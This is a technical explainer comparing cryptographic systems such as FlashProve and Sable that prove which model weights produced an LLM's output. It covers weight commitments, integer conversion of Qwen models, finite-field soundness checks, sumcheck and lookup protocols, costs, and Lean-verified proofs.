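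FlashProve's hiding commitment has such a limit, which Solberg puts at 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, which agrees with the roughly 16 million that Help Net Security reports. Because the limit applies to batches, a host that proved requests one at a time could prove only 688,127. At about 110 tokens per second, one H100 GPU would need nearly five years to prove 16.5 million requests of 1,024 tokens each. A service with a thousand such GPUs would need less than two days.

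The host then has to repeat the setup, which takes only about 39 minutes, but someone again has to vouch for the identifier. If the host draws new random values, the new commitment differs from the old one even when the weights are the same. Clients can't check for themselves that only the random values have changed, so either the host would have to prove that both commitments contain the same weights, or a party the clients trust would have to confirm it. The limit also doesn't prevent every leak. Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights, a risk that this version of FlashProve does not address.

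Song's own commitment has no limit on the number of proofs. The prover checks the encoded values inside the proof and never reveals them, so the verifier learns only which positions were checked. But the provider has to store about 64 bytes of encoded data per weight, or roughly 26 terabytes for a model with 400 billion weights. Song also lists part of the zero-knowledge argument for the newest and fastest version of the prover as an open question, so it is too early to treat the leakage problem as solved.

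### Fine-tunes, adapters and compressed copies

Different sets of weights often share a model name, so the name doesn't identify which set a commitment fixes. Anthropic tested FlashProve on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had made from Meta's model. Anthropic then converted that version to integer arithmetic. A reader who sees "Llama 4 Maverick" next to a valid proof could easily and mistakenly assume that the proof covers Meta's own weights.

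Even a faithful compressed copy gives a different commitment. In the earlier example, a 4-bit format turned a weight of 0.437 into 0.4. If a conversion program rounds weights to steps of 1/256, the developer's weight becomes the integer 112 and the third party's becomes 102. Someone with Meta's checkpoint can't compute the 4-bit release's commitment without the third party's file or the exact procedure that produced it. A useful registry entry would therefore name the file, its publisher and its number format as well as the model. Since hosts on OpenRouter declare different number formats, a single model name there could need several entries.

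Fine-tuning changes the weights and so produces a new commitment. Merging an adapter does the same. An adapter is a set of small matrices that a developer trains in place of the full weights, and the host merges it by adding their product to the original matrix. In a model of Qwen2.5-32B's size, an adapter for a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix might have 163,840 numbers, and merging it can change all 26 million entries of that matrix. If the host keeps the adapter separate, the model performs an extra calculation that the base model's proof does not cover, so the host needs a new description of the computation and therefore a new h_circ.

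Comparing two models' digests doesn't show how much the models differ. A fine-tune that removes a model's refusals and one that only teaches it a company's product names both produce digests that look unrelated to the original's. If the new model was made by merging an adapter into a base checkpoint, the host can publish the adapter and the merging program so that anyone can recompute the new commitment from the base checkpoint. A full fine-tune is much harder to check because outsiders would have to repeat the training run exactly. They can confirm which file the host committed to, but they usually have to trust the host about which model it was derived from. Confirming the original model doesn't establish whether its safety tests still apply to the derived one.

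Identifiers can also change while the weights stay the same. Song's identifier covers the hidden prompts as well as the weights, so editing the system prompt produces a new identifier. The provider can reuse the weight commitment and redo only the configuration part, although the current software still has to repeat the setup proof. Under Sable, the same edit leaves C_W unchanged.

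## Rewriting the model in integer arithmetic

The proof covers only integer arithmetic because the prover describes the computation as a long list of equations, which the verifier checks in a finite field. In Sable, this field is the set of integers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and each sum or product is replaced by its remainder after division by p.

Floating-point arithmetic fits this scheme badly because its results depend on the order of operations. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 when the program adds the fours one at a time, and 1,010 when it adds them to each other first. Solberg notes that a proof about floating-point inference would have to fix the order of every sum, and current GPU programs don't do this.

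Sable's integer version permits exactly one result for every rounding, tie and random draw. If the equations allowed more than one, the host could choose between them. A proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B contains about 83 billion intermediate values, so even a little freedom in each rounding would give the host many ways to change which of two nearly tied tokens is output, and the proof would still verify.

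### One row through a matrix product

In Qwen2.5-32B, each token has a row of 5,120 numbers called the residual stream, and each of the 64 layers reads this row and adds to it. Sable stores the numbers as 24-bit integers in units of 1/1,024. For example, it would store a row of four numbers, 1.5, −0.65, 0.3 and 3.0, as 1,536, −666, 307 and 3,072.

Matrix products take smaller numbers, from −127 to 127. The program divides the whole row by the smallest power of two that makes every entry fit, and rounds to the nearest integer. Dividing by 16 would leave the largest entry at 192, so it divides by 32 and gets

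48, −21, 10, 96,

each in units of 1/32. Suppose the weights in one column of the matrix are 50, −20, 127 and −35, in units of 1/128. The dot product is

48·50 + (−21)·(−20) + 10·127 + 96·(−35) = 2,400 + 420 + 1,270 − 3,360 = 730.

The result is in units of 1/32 · 1/128 = 1/4,096. To return to units of 1/1,024, the program divides by 4, which in binary means shifting the number two places to the right. That gives 182.5, which Sable rounds up to 183. Many programs round a half to the nearest even number and would get 182, so the definition must specify the rounding rule.

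The program can add the products before shifting because the row has a single scale and so does the column of weights. All four products are therefore in the same unit, and their sum is exact. If each weight had its own scale, the program would have to shift and round every product before adding.

The integer result represents about 0.179, whereas the unrounded row gives about 0.165. In a row of thousands of entries, many of these rounding errors cancel, but the model still loses some accuracy.

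The definition also has to include the choice of 32. If the host could divide by 64 instead, the row would become 24, −10, 5 and 48, the dot product 355, and the final result 178 instead of 183. Both results are defensible roundings of the same computation, so Sable's proof has to show that the next smaller power of two would not have fitted.

Other systems allow more deviation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) builds on the code of DeepProve, whose normalization equations accept any value within an error bound. Lim and Yong have not proved that every accepted value leads to the same tokens. They also cite a construction by Or Zamir in which small deviations in each layer steer a network's final result, so tight limits on each layer do not by themselves guarantee the correct output.

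### Normalization, attention and the gate

Between matrix products, a transformer applies functions such as square roots and exponentials, which don't always give integers for integer inputs. Sable replaces each function with a table of integers.

RMSNorm, which comes before the first matrix product of a layer, divides a row by its root mean square so that all rows have a similar size. For the row 48, −21, 10, 96, the program adds the squares and a 1 that rules out division by zero:

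2,304 + 441 + 100 + 9,216 + 1 = 12,062.

The table covers only numbers from 16,384 to 65,535, so the program multiplies by 4 and gets 48,248. A factor of 4 inside a square root is a factor of 2 outside it, which the shift after the next matrix product can absorb. The table entry for 48,248 is

127 · 2¹⁵ / √48,248 ≈ 18,946.

Multiplying the row by 18,946, dividing by 2¹⁵ and rounding gives 28, −12, 6 and 56, which have the same proportions as before, up to rounding. The program no longer needs to keep track of the division by 32, because RMSNorm cancels any factor common to all entries.

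The next matrix product yields a query, a key and a value for each token. Attention compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to and including itself, and the resulting scores determine how much of each value the token takes in. In the original model a softmax turns the scores into weights. Sable subtracts every score from the row's maximum and looks up the difference x in a table of

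1,024 · exp(−x·s), rounded to the nearest integer,

where s is the real size of one unit of score. Suppose the scores are 5,000, 4,500 and 3,000, and s is 1/724. The differences are 0, 500 and 2,000:

| Score | Difference from maximum | Table entry | Share of the total | Exact softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0 | 1,024 | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| 4,500 | 500 | 513 | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 65 | 4.1% | 4.0% |

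Subtracting the maximum keeps every table entry between 0 and 1,024. A token whose weight would be less than 1/2,048 of the largest gets a weight of zero.

If the three tokens have the values 100, −40 and 20 in some coordinate, the weighted sum is 1,024·100 − 513·40 + 65·20 = 83,180. This sum must be divided by 1,602, the total of the table entries. Sable does this by multiplying by a reciprocal from another table, and gets 6,648 in units of 1/128, or 51.94. Exact division would give 51.92. Another matrix product, like the one in the first example, turns the results into numbers that the program adds to the residual stream. If a sum leaves the 24-bit range, the program replaces it with the nearest number within it.

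The second half of the layer normalizes the row again and multiplies it by two separate matrices. One of the results, the gate, goes through the function SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which Sable reads from a table with inputs from −16,384 to 16,384. The program multiplies the SiLU output by the other result entry by entry, scales the row back to 8 bits, multiplies it by a third matrix to return it to 5,120 entries, and adds it to the residual stream.

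After the last layer, the logits are integers in units of 1/256, and the sampling rule described earlier picks the token. The rule's table also rounds small probabilities to zero, so a token less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the top one can never appear. The original model could produce such a token, and this matters to an auditor who draws many samples to look for rare behaviour.

### Equations that hold only modulo p

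A clock that shows 9 will show 2 five hours later. Arithmetic in a finite field wraps around in the same way when it reaches p, which in Sable is

p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 2,130,706,433.

An equation can therefore hold in the field and be false for ordinary integers. Take the step that rounded 730/4 to 183. The proof doesn't repeat the division. Given a claimed result c, it checks that

730 + 2 − 4c

is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Among the integers only c = 183 passes. In the field, c = 532,676,791 passes too, because 732 − 4·532,676,791 = 1 − p, which leaves the remainder 1. A host could use this number in place of 183, and every later step would follow correctly from it. Sable blocks the forgery by also checking that c lies in the 24-bit range.

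The general remedy is a bound on every equation. If an equation holds modulo p, its two sides differ by a multiple of p. If the size limits on the numbers involved keep that difference below p, the only multiple left is zero, and the equation holds for integers too. Solberg works out such a limit for every equation in the system. For sums in a matrix product, the largest possible value is

2¹⁵ · 127² = 32,768 · 16,129 = 528,515,072,

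which is just below 2²⁹ and about a quarter of p. The longest sum in Qwen2.5-32B has 27,648 terms, so it stays within the limit. The rounding check adds further terms to the sum, and its limit is 2³⁰·⁹, still below p.

| Quantity | How large it can get | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum in a matrix product | 2¹⁵ · 127² | 528,515,072 |
| Attention score | 128 · 180² | 4,147,200 |
| Total of the softmax entries, for up to 2²⁰ tokens | 2²⁰ · 2¹⁰ | 1,073,741,824 |
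| Weighted sum of values over 4,096 tokens | 2¹² · 2¹⁰ · 127 | 532,676,608 |
| Total of the sampling weights | 2¹² · 152,064 | 622,854,144 |

These limits shaped the integer version. With 16-bit inputs, two products of the largest size would already exceed p. Sable adds up the attention values in blocks of 4,096 tokens, and rounds each block before combining them, because the sum over a longer text could wrap. More precise queries and keys would help accuracy, but at 12 bits the scores could reach 2³⁰, far beyond the 2²³ entries of the exponential table. (The 8-bit products also suit GPUs, which have circuits for exactly this kind of arithmetic.)

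A single missing limit can break the proof. In RMSNorm, suppose the sum of squares is 130,050. An honest program divides it by 4 to reach the table's range. But 130,050 · 2¹⁴ equals p + 32,767, so a dishonest host could claim to have multiplied by 2¹⁴ and got 32,767, which is also in range. The next shift would then be off by eight places, a factor of 256. Sable rules this out by allowing the multiplication only for sums below 65,536.

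Solberg also built forgeries to test the limits. One was for a small model that normalizes its queries and keys, as the Qwen3 models do, and it used a far too large power of two to scale the query and key rows to 8 bits. This changed every token the model generated. The finished system rejects this forgery, but would have accepted it if one equation had not been divided by 4, because the undivided numbers can exceed p.

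Another gap involved steps that multiply a number by shifting it to the left. If the result exceeds p, it may wrap around to a small number that looks plausible. A random search during development found such cases, and Solberg then added a limit on the input. The limit applies to ordinary text too. In a sample from Wikipedia, 1.7% of the rows in the two affected matrix products needed a left shift.

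### Larger fields

With a much larger prime, the intermediate values of a model never come near the point where arithmetic wraps. Two earlier systems, zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) and zkGPT (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), use primes of about 255 bits, and zkGPT proved GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds. But with primes of this size, each number takes 32 bytes instead of four, and a multiplication takes many machine operations. Lim and Yong, who also use a prime of this size, calculate that the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take up 2.24 terabytes as field elements. In Sable's field they would take up 280 gigabytes. FlashProve's 64-bit field lies in between.

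Solberg criticises zkLLM and zkGPT for approximating the non-linear functions without defining the integer result exactly. This gap may matter little for catching a host that runs a smaller model, the fraud Qu and colleagues had in mind, but it matters more for a claim that an exact reply is the only correct one.

A conversion can use wide integers and still define its operations exactly. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Wang (2025) converts DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, to mostly 64-bit integers. Wang defines the square root as the largest integer whose square does not exceed the mean of the squares plus one, so only one value qualifies. Wang computes exponentials as powers of two. For example, e to the power −2.76 is 2 to the power −3.98, so the program looks up 2 to the power −0.98 in a small table and halves the result three times. Sable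 instead has a table entry for every possible difference between scores, more than eight million in all. Wang's wide integers increased the model's size from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes.

### Calibration and inputs with no output

Because the integers have fixed ranges, the conversion program must choose what one unit stands for at each point in the model. If the unit is too coarse, rounding destroys information, and if it is too fine, large values don't fit. The program chooses the units during a trial run on sample text, called calibration.

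Lim and Yong found that the residual stream needs far more precision than the inputs to matrix products. Their first conversion of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, gave both 12 bits, and the model wrote nonsense. Given the text the original model had written so far, it chose the same next token as the original only 16% of the time. They then kept the residual stream at about 24 bits and reduced precision only where an operation required it, which raised agreement to 89%. The test had just 16 prompts, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The residual stream probably needs more precision because every layer adds to it, so an error made there stays in the input to all later layers. Using 16 bits everywhere instead did not work because it exceeded an arithmetic limit.

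Extreme values also mattered. When Lim and Yong set the ranges to ignore the top and bottom 0.1% of values in the calibration text, agreement fell to 3%. The ranges therefore have to cover values that may rarely occur in calibration text, and no finite sample guarantees that they will.

An honest prover must refuse any input for which the integer version has no defined output. With Qwen2.5, this happens in three cases: an input to the SiLU table exceeds 16,384 in absolute value, a shift in one of two matrix products falls outside the range from −16 to 24, or a left shift pushes a number out of the 24-bit range. Clipping these values, as Sable does elsewhere, would define the output, but the clipping step for queries, keys and values requires recording three numbers per output, compared with one for plain rounding.

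The first token of a prompt can attend only to itself, so its activations depend on that token alone. For some tokens, they are far larger than any in ordinary text. The conversion program therefore tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position and adjusts the units until all the activations fit. For Qwen3-32B, it had to make the unit of the residual stream four times coarser. The seven rare tokens that had caused failures in that model did so because their rows were too small, which put the required shifts outside the permitted range. Solberg now sets such a shift to the nearest permitted value, which did not change the predictions on Wikipedia text or the answers to maths problems.

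The scan of 3.45 million tokens described earlier found no failures after these changes. However, the sample is less varied than its size suggests, because more than half of the tokens come from 1,319 maths prompts that all begin with the same eight worked examples. Even if all 3,464 sequences of ordinary text were independent, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 1,150. The scan therefore can't establish the one-in-a-million rate that Song aims for in FlashProve-Next.

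## How the proof is built and checked, and what it costs

Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B has to account for about 83 billion intermediate values and 108 billion table lookups. A verifier that checked these one at a time would do at least as much work as running the model. The protocol therefore turns the equations into claims about polynomials, which the verifier can test at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if a dishonest prover sends a wrong polynomial, a check at a random point from a large field will almost certainly expose it.

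### Sumcheck

Sumcheck, a protocol from 1992, convinces a verifier of the total of a long list without making the verifier add it up. Take the list 1, 1, 3, 6, and keep only remainders modulo 101. Label the four entries with the bit pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The polynomial

g(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂

has exactly these values at the four bit pairs. No other polynomial does so without raising a variable above the first power, and mathematicians call g the multilinear extension of the list. It also has values at pairs such as (5, 7), which correspond to no entry, and the protocol makes use of them.

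The prover claims that the list adds up to 11.

1. The prover adds g(X, 0) and g(X, 1), leaving the first variable open, and sends the result, 7X + 2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11, and then draws a random challenge, 5. Since 7·5 + 2 = 37, the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 37.
2. The prover sends g(5, Y) = 11 + 15Y. The verifier checks that 11 + 26 = 37 and draws another challenge, 7. Since 11 + 15·7 = 116, which leaves the remainder 15, the claim becomes g(5, 7) = 15.
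3. The verifier computes g(5, 7) = 1 + 10 + 105 = 116, finds the same remainder, and accepts.

Each round halves the number of terms, so a list of a billion entries takes 30 rounds.

Suppose the prover had claimed 12 instead. The correct polynomial, 7X + 2, would fail the first check, so the prover might send 8X + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 do add up to 12. This line meets the correct one only at X = 0. With the challenge 5, the prover has to defend a sum of 42 when the true sum is 37. Sending 11 + 20Y passes the next check, but the challenge 7 then commits the prover to g(5, 7) = 50, while the verifier computes 15 and rejects the proof. The prover goes undetected only if one of the two challenges falls on the single value where its line meets the correct one, which has a probability of at most 2 in 101. Sable draws these challenges from an enlarged field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, and Solberg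 bounds the probability that a false claim goes undetected in any one sumcheck round at about 2⁻¹²⁰.

The verifier still has to evaluate g once at the end. That is easy for four entries, but not for a matrix of 26 million weights that the verifier doesn't have. In that case the value has to come from the weight commitment.

### Matrix products

The matrix with rows (3, −1) and (0, 4) turned the list (2, 1) into (5, 4). To check this product, the verifier first condenses the output into one number. The multilinear extension of (5, 4) is 5 − X, and at the random point 10 it equals −5. This is a mixture of the two outputs, −9·5 + 10·4. Mixing the rows of the matrix in the same proportions gives

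−9·(3, −1) + 10·(0, 4) = (−27, 49),

so if the product is right, −27·2 + 49·1 must also be −5. It is.

Sumcheck reduces this sum to a single point. The extension of (−27, 49) is −27 + 76Y, and that of the input (2, 1) is 2 − Y. The prover sends their product, −54 + 179Y − 76Y². Its values at 0 and 1 are −54 and 49, which add to −5. At the challenge 3, the polynomial equals −201, which is 1 modulo 101. The verifier now needs only the matrix's extension at (10, 3) and the input's extension at 3. Both equal −1 modulo 101, so their product is 1, as required.

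In general, for a product C = A·B and random points r and s, the starting equation is

C̃(r, s) = Σₖ Ã(r, k) · B̃(k, s),

where the tilde marks the multilinear extension. A claim about a whole matrix of outputs becomes one claim about the inputs and one about the weights.

Proving a matrix product takes far fewer operations than computing it. Multiplying 4,096 rows by a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix takes 107 billion multiplications, while the proof takes a few field operations for each of the 47 million entries in the two factors. Matrix products therefore make up most of the work of running a model but a much smaller part of the work of proving the run. Most of the difficulty in proving comes from the rounding and the non-linear functions.

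### Lookups

Sable handles rounding, range limits and non-linear functions by looking up values in one public table of 2²⁶ (about 67 million) rows. For example, rounding 730/4 to 183 is valid if 730 + 2 − 4·183 is in the list 0, 1, 2, 3. A softmax step is valid if the pair (500, 513) is in the list of exponentials. The prover must show that every such value is in the table.

The method, known as LogUp, compares two sums of fractions. Say that three rounding steps looked up the values 0, 3 and 3. The prover first commits to how often each table entry came up: once for 0 and twice for 3. Then the verifier draws a random number Z and checks that

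1/Z + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) = 1/Z + 2/(Z − 3).

The left side has one fraction per lookup, and the right side has one per table entry that occurs. If a dishonest prover looks up 5 instead of the second 3, the left side contains 1/(Z − 5), which no combination of fractions for the entries 0 to 3 can match at every Z. For Z = 10, the denominators on the left are 10, 7 and 5, whose inverses modulo 101 are 91, 29 and 81. The left side is then 91 + 29 + 81 = 201, which reduces to 100, and the right side is 91 + 2·29 = 149, which reduces to 48. The prover must fix the counts before learning Z, because otherwise it could choose them to make both sides agree.

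If a row has two or more entries, the verifier draws a random coefficient for each position, and the prover uses these coefficients to combine the row into a single number. A tag at the front of the row keeps an entry of the exponential table from passing as an entry of another table. The prover adds the fractions in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, and proves each level of this tree by sumcheck.

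Finite fields cause a problem here too. Modulo 101, a prover could look up the forbidden value 5 without being caught by doing it exactly 101 times, since 101/(Z − 5) is zero. In Sable's field this trick needs p lookups of the same value, about 2.13 billion, and a proof for 4,096 tokens contains 50 times that many lookups. Solberg therefore divides the lookups into chunks of at most 2³⁰, roughly half of p, and gives each chunk its own counts. A proof for 4,096 tokens has 103 chunks.

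Lookups take a lot of time on long texts because the attention step needs one for every pair of tokens in every attention head. In an early profile of 16,384-token proofs, the softmax lookups took 1.25 of the 4.2 seconds the prover spent on each layer's main proving pass.

### From the reply back to the prompt

Sable's prover goes through the model twice. On the first pass it runs the integer version forwards, from the prompt to the last token. It commits to the intermediate values of each layer and counts the lookups. It gets Z and the other random numbers only after this, so it can't adjust the values to suit them.

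On the second pass, the prover works backwards from the reply. With greedy decoding, it first shows that no token in the vocabulary of 152,064 has a higher logit than the chosen one. This leaves a claim about the logits at one random point. The logits come from a matrix product, so sumcheck turns this claim into one about the output weights and one about the output of layer 64. The proof for layer 64 then turns the claim about its output into a claim about its input, which is the output of layer 63. It also leaves claims about the layer's weights and committed values. The prover repeats this for each layer down to the embedding table, which gives each token its first row of numbers. The verifier knows the tokens, so it knows which rows the model should have read, and the last claim concerns only the committed embedding table.

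The intermediate values of a 16,384-token proof would fill several terabytes, far more than fits in a GPU's memory, so the prover keeps only the residual stream between layers and recomputes the rest as needed. After the first pass, it rebuilds each layer's values twice. Each rebuild takes only about 42 milliseconds per layer for 4,096 tokens.

### Opening the commitment

The verifier now has many claims, each that the extension of a committed column has a certain value at a certain point. Random coefficients and further rounds of sumcheck reduce these to a single claim about a combination of all the columns. The prover must then open the commitment, which means proving the claimed value without sending the columns.

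For example, Sable encodes the earlier column, with weights 3 and 2, by evaluating f(X) = 3 + 2X at pairs of points X and −X. The values are 5 and 1 at the points 1 and −1, and 23 and −17 at 10 and −10. The prover claims that the extension of the column has the value (1 − 4)·3 + 4·2 = −1 at the point 4.

Anyone can recover the two weights from each pair. Half the sum gives 3, and the difference divided by 2X gives 2. Multiplying the first weight by −3 and the second by 4, then adding the results, gives −1 for both pairs, so the four encoded values have folded into two copies of the claimed value. If the prover had changed 23 to 24, the second pair would have given 28 modulo 101, which doesn't match the −1 from the first pair.

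A full-length column has 2²⁴ encoded values, so the prover folds them repeatedly, with a new random number each time, until only 32 numbers remain, which it sends in full. The verifier picks 153 random positions, receives the committed values there with their Merkle paths, and checks only the folds at those positions. According to Solberg's analysis, a prover with a false claim passes the check at one position with probability at most about 0.717, so it passes all 153 with probability at most about 2⁻⁷³.

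These spot checks account for most of the proof's size. A 4,096-token proof has about 32,600 columns, and each checked position reveals four 4-byte values from every column. The 153 positions therefore take up about 80 megabytes of the 134.8 MiB (141 megabyte) total. An early version of Sable had 84,800 columns and produced proofs of 360 MiB. Packing the values into fewer, longer columns and sharing Merkle paths reduced the size, but required committing to 2.5% more numbers. The same round of changes cut the verifier's hashing from 17.8 million steps to 4.2 million.

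### Removing the interaction

All of this assumes that a verifier is present to draw the random numbers. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces those draws with a hash. In the sumcheck example, the prover would hash the claim 11 together with the polynomial 7X + 2 to get the first challenge, then add 11 + 15Y to the hashed text to get the second. If the prover changes a polynomial to suit a challenge, the hash produces a different challenge. Anyone who receives the proof can check the challenges by repeating the hashing.

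The hashed text has to begin with the statement, or the prover could choose the statement after seeing the challenges. Each challenge must also come after everything it tests. In Sable, the lookup counts enter the hash before Z, and the 153 positions come last. A 4,096-token proof uses about half a million challenges.

Without a live verifier, a dishonest prover can keep altering a message slightly in private to get new challenges, until it gets ones that its false proof passes. In the example modulo 101, about fifty attempts would be enough. To slow down each attempt, Sable requires the prover to solve a puzzle that takes about 2³⁰ (roughly a billion) hash evaluations before it learns the positions.

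Solberg counts this puzzle in the interactive proof's soundness error of about 2⁻¹⁰³. This is an upper bound on the chance that the challenge in any one round turns a false claim into a true one. For the finished file, a prover who evaluates the hash Q times can get a false claim accepted with a probability of at most about Q · 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴. An attacker who makes 2⁸⁰ evaluations, about 10²⁴, would have a chance of at most about one in 11 million.

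The bound assumes that the hash function returns random values (the random-oracle model), which nobody can prove of a real hash function. It also assumes that no one can find two inputs with the same digest, since the Merkle trees would otherwise be unreliable, and that the weights behind C_W lie in the permitted range.

One step of the argument also lacks a published theorem. Sable combines columns of different lengths, commits only to every second fold and uses fewer positions than the simplest analysis would require. Solberg knows of no theorem that covers this exact combination and instead chains together known results about Reed-Solomon codes. The resulting error term is about 2⁻¹⁶³, so small inaccuracies in the estimate would make no difference. This is still the part of the paper that most needs independent review, because a mistake in how the results are chained together could matter.

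### Speed, size and price

Full proofs of large models are recent. In 2024, zkLLM could prove one inference of a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes. DeepProve, which Gailly and colleagues will present at CCS 2026, a peer-reviewed security conference, reaches 1,855 tokens per minute with the work spread across several machines. The only figures here for NanoZK come from *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a survey posted on GitHub. According to the survey, NanoZK takes 24 milliseconds to verify a layer, and its proofs are about 70 times smaller than those of EZKL, an older general-purpose tool.

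Two other systems work on a larger scale. According to Infobae, Anthropic's technical report states that VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick. FlashProve would prove the same number in about nine seconds, though the VerInf figure comes from a competitor. Attestable, a company that announced its product and $20 million in funding in August 2026, reports 53 to 77 tokens per second but has not published its code. The company labels its benchmarks as alpha results, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

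Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) classes FlashProve as a zkSNARK, a type of proof that is short, quick to check and zero-knowledge. Like Sable, it uses Reed-Solomon codes and Merkle trees. It handles requests in batches of 24, so the table's 9.3 seconds per request is an average over a batch that takes about 3.7 minutes.

| System | Model and tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | Zero knowledge | Public code | Status of figures |
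| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | – | under 15 minutes per inference | – | – | yes | – | self-reported |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | several machines | 1,855 tokens per minute | – | 1 to 3.7 s | – | yes | self-reported, conference paper |
| NanoZK | one layer | – | – | about 1/70 of EZKL's | 24 ms per layer | yes | – | second-hand |
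| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,000 tokens | – | 14.3 hours | – | – | – | – | second-hand, from a competitor |
| Attestable | a different model, up to 16K tokens | one H100 | 53 to 77 tokens per second | – | – | claimed | no | self-reported, unreviewed |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | one H100, 24 CPU cores | 9.3 s per request | 18.78 MB | 17 s on 24 threads, 21 s on one | yes | yes | self-reported, unreviewed |
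| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | one RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s on one CPU core | no | yes | self-reported, unreviewed |

(A dash marks a missing figure.)

The rows differ in too many ways to rank by speed. NanoZK's 24 milliseconds cover only one of a model's dozens of layers. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, roughly half as many as Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg adjusts for the number of active parameters and finds that FlashProve and Sable take about the same time per token, although FlashProve also hides the weights and works on shorter texts. By the same measure, FlashProve is 6 to 11 times faster than Sable on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which, like Maverick, activates only some of its parameters for each token.

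Both systems need a lot of memory. FlashProve runs on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and also needs about 290 gigabytes of host memory. Sable uses 37 GiB of GPU memory and 101 GiB of host memory for 4,096 tokens, rising to 72 GiB and 175 GiB for 16,384 tokens. A sequence of 32,000 tokens did not fit on Solberg's 96-gigabyte GPU.

Proving several sequences together saves time because they share the work on the weights and the table. Sable takes 253 seconds to prove four sequences of 4,096 tokens together, compared with 370 seconds for four separate proofs. A single sequence of 16,384 tokens, the same total, takes 398 seconds because attention compares each token with all earlier ones. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, proving a single sequence costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and 28 cents for 16,384. These times exclude a one-off compilation of about 24 minutes on each new machine.

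Solberg plans to shrink Sable's proofs by recursion, which means making a second, smaller proof that the verifier would accept the original. The first component, which proves the verifier's hashing, would add about 6% to the proving time. The rest, including the layers that would make the proof zero-knowledge, has not been built yet.

### Why the overheads differ

Anthropic gives FlashProve's overhead as 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time, and Solberg gives Sable's as 41 to 50 times. The two developers used different baselines, so the lower figure does not mean that Sable is more efficient.

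Anthropic's baseline is vLLM, a widely used serving program, running Maverick on eight H100s in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Help Net Security reports a per-GPU overhead of about 72 times across runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The overhead probably rises with load because a busy server processes prompts more efficiently, while the prover's speed stays about the same.

Solberg's baseline is a purpose-built engine that runs the integer version. It takes 1.86 seconds to process a request of 4,096 tokens, including 16 that it generates, and the proof takes 50 times as long. SGLang, another common serving program, does the equivalent work in FP8 in a little over a second, so the proof takes about 90 times as long as SGLang.

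Even that figure isn't quite comparable with Anthropic's, which Song describes as relative to prefill time (the time taken to process the prompt). SGLang spends 0.46 seconds on the prefill of 4,096 tokens and the rest of its time generating the reply. Relative to prefill alone, Sable's overhead would be about 200.

The length of the reply has a similar effect. Proving time depends on the total number of tokens and hardly at all on how many of them the model generated, whereas serving takes much longer for generated tokens than for prompt tokens. Solberg's engine takes 37.4 milliseconds per generated token. If 1,000 of the 4,096 tokens were generated, the engine would take about 38 seconds and the proof would take only 2.4 times as long. The ratio would be higher for a commercial host, which generates tokens for many users at once and so spends far less GPU time on each.

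A slow baseline can also make a prover's overhead ratio look low. With 4,096 tokens, Sable's proof for Qwen3-30B-A3B takes only 17 times as long as the baseline, but it still takes 84.7 seconds. The baseline engine must therefore have needed about five seconds, more than twice as long as for the dense Qwen2.5-32B, even though Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth as many parameters per token. A host can estimate its costs better from proving time and GPU price than from the ratio.

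### What the Lean proofs cover

Soundness proofs for these systems are long and intricate, and few people check them. VEIL, a tool for adding zero knowledge to hash-based proofs, relied on about 30 pages of unreviewed argument. Its developers at Succinct, a company that builds proof systems, were unwilling to release software on that basis and turned to formal verification, as they explain in Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*.

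Anthropic's team did the same for FlashProve, using Lean. In Lean, a person or an AI model writes definitions, a theorem and every step of its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms. A bug in the kernel could make it accept a false theorem. A blog post from Xena, a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, mentions one such bug (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to contain the same bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

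A badly stated theorem is harder to catch. The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the theorem as written, which may differ from what the author meant. Suppose the theorem says that every proof the verifier accepts belongs to a true statement. If a mistake in the definitions makes the verifier reject every proof, the theorem holds but is worthless. Xena warns that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. FlashProve also includes a proof of completeness, which means that the verifier accepts an honest prover's proofs and so rules out this particular mistake.

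The Lean theorems establish completeness, soundness and zero knowledge for the protocol, and they also cover the slow Lean verifier. Song adds that the soundness and zero-knowledge theorems apply to single requests, and that zero knowledge for batches still lacks a formal proof. Anthropic measured FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second on batches of 24, so the zero-knowledge theorem does not cover that configuration.

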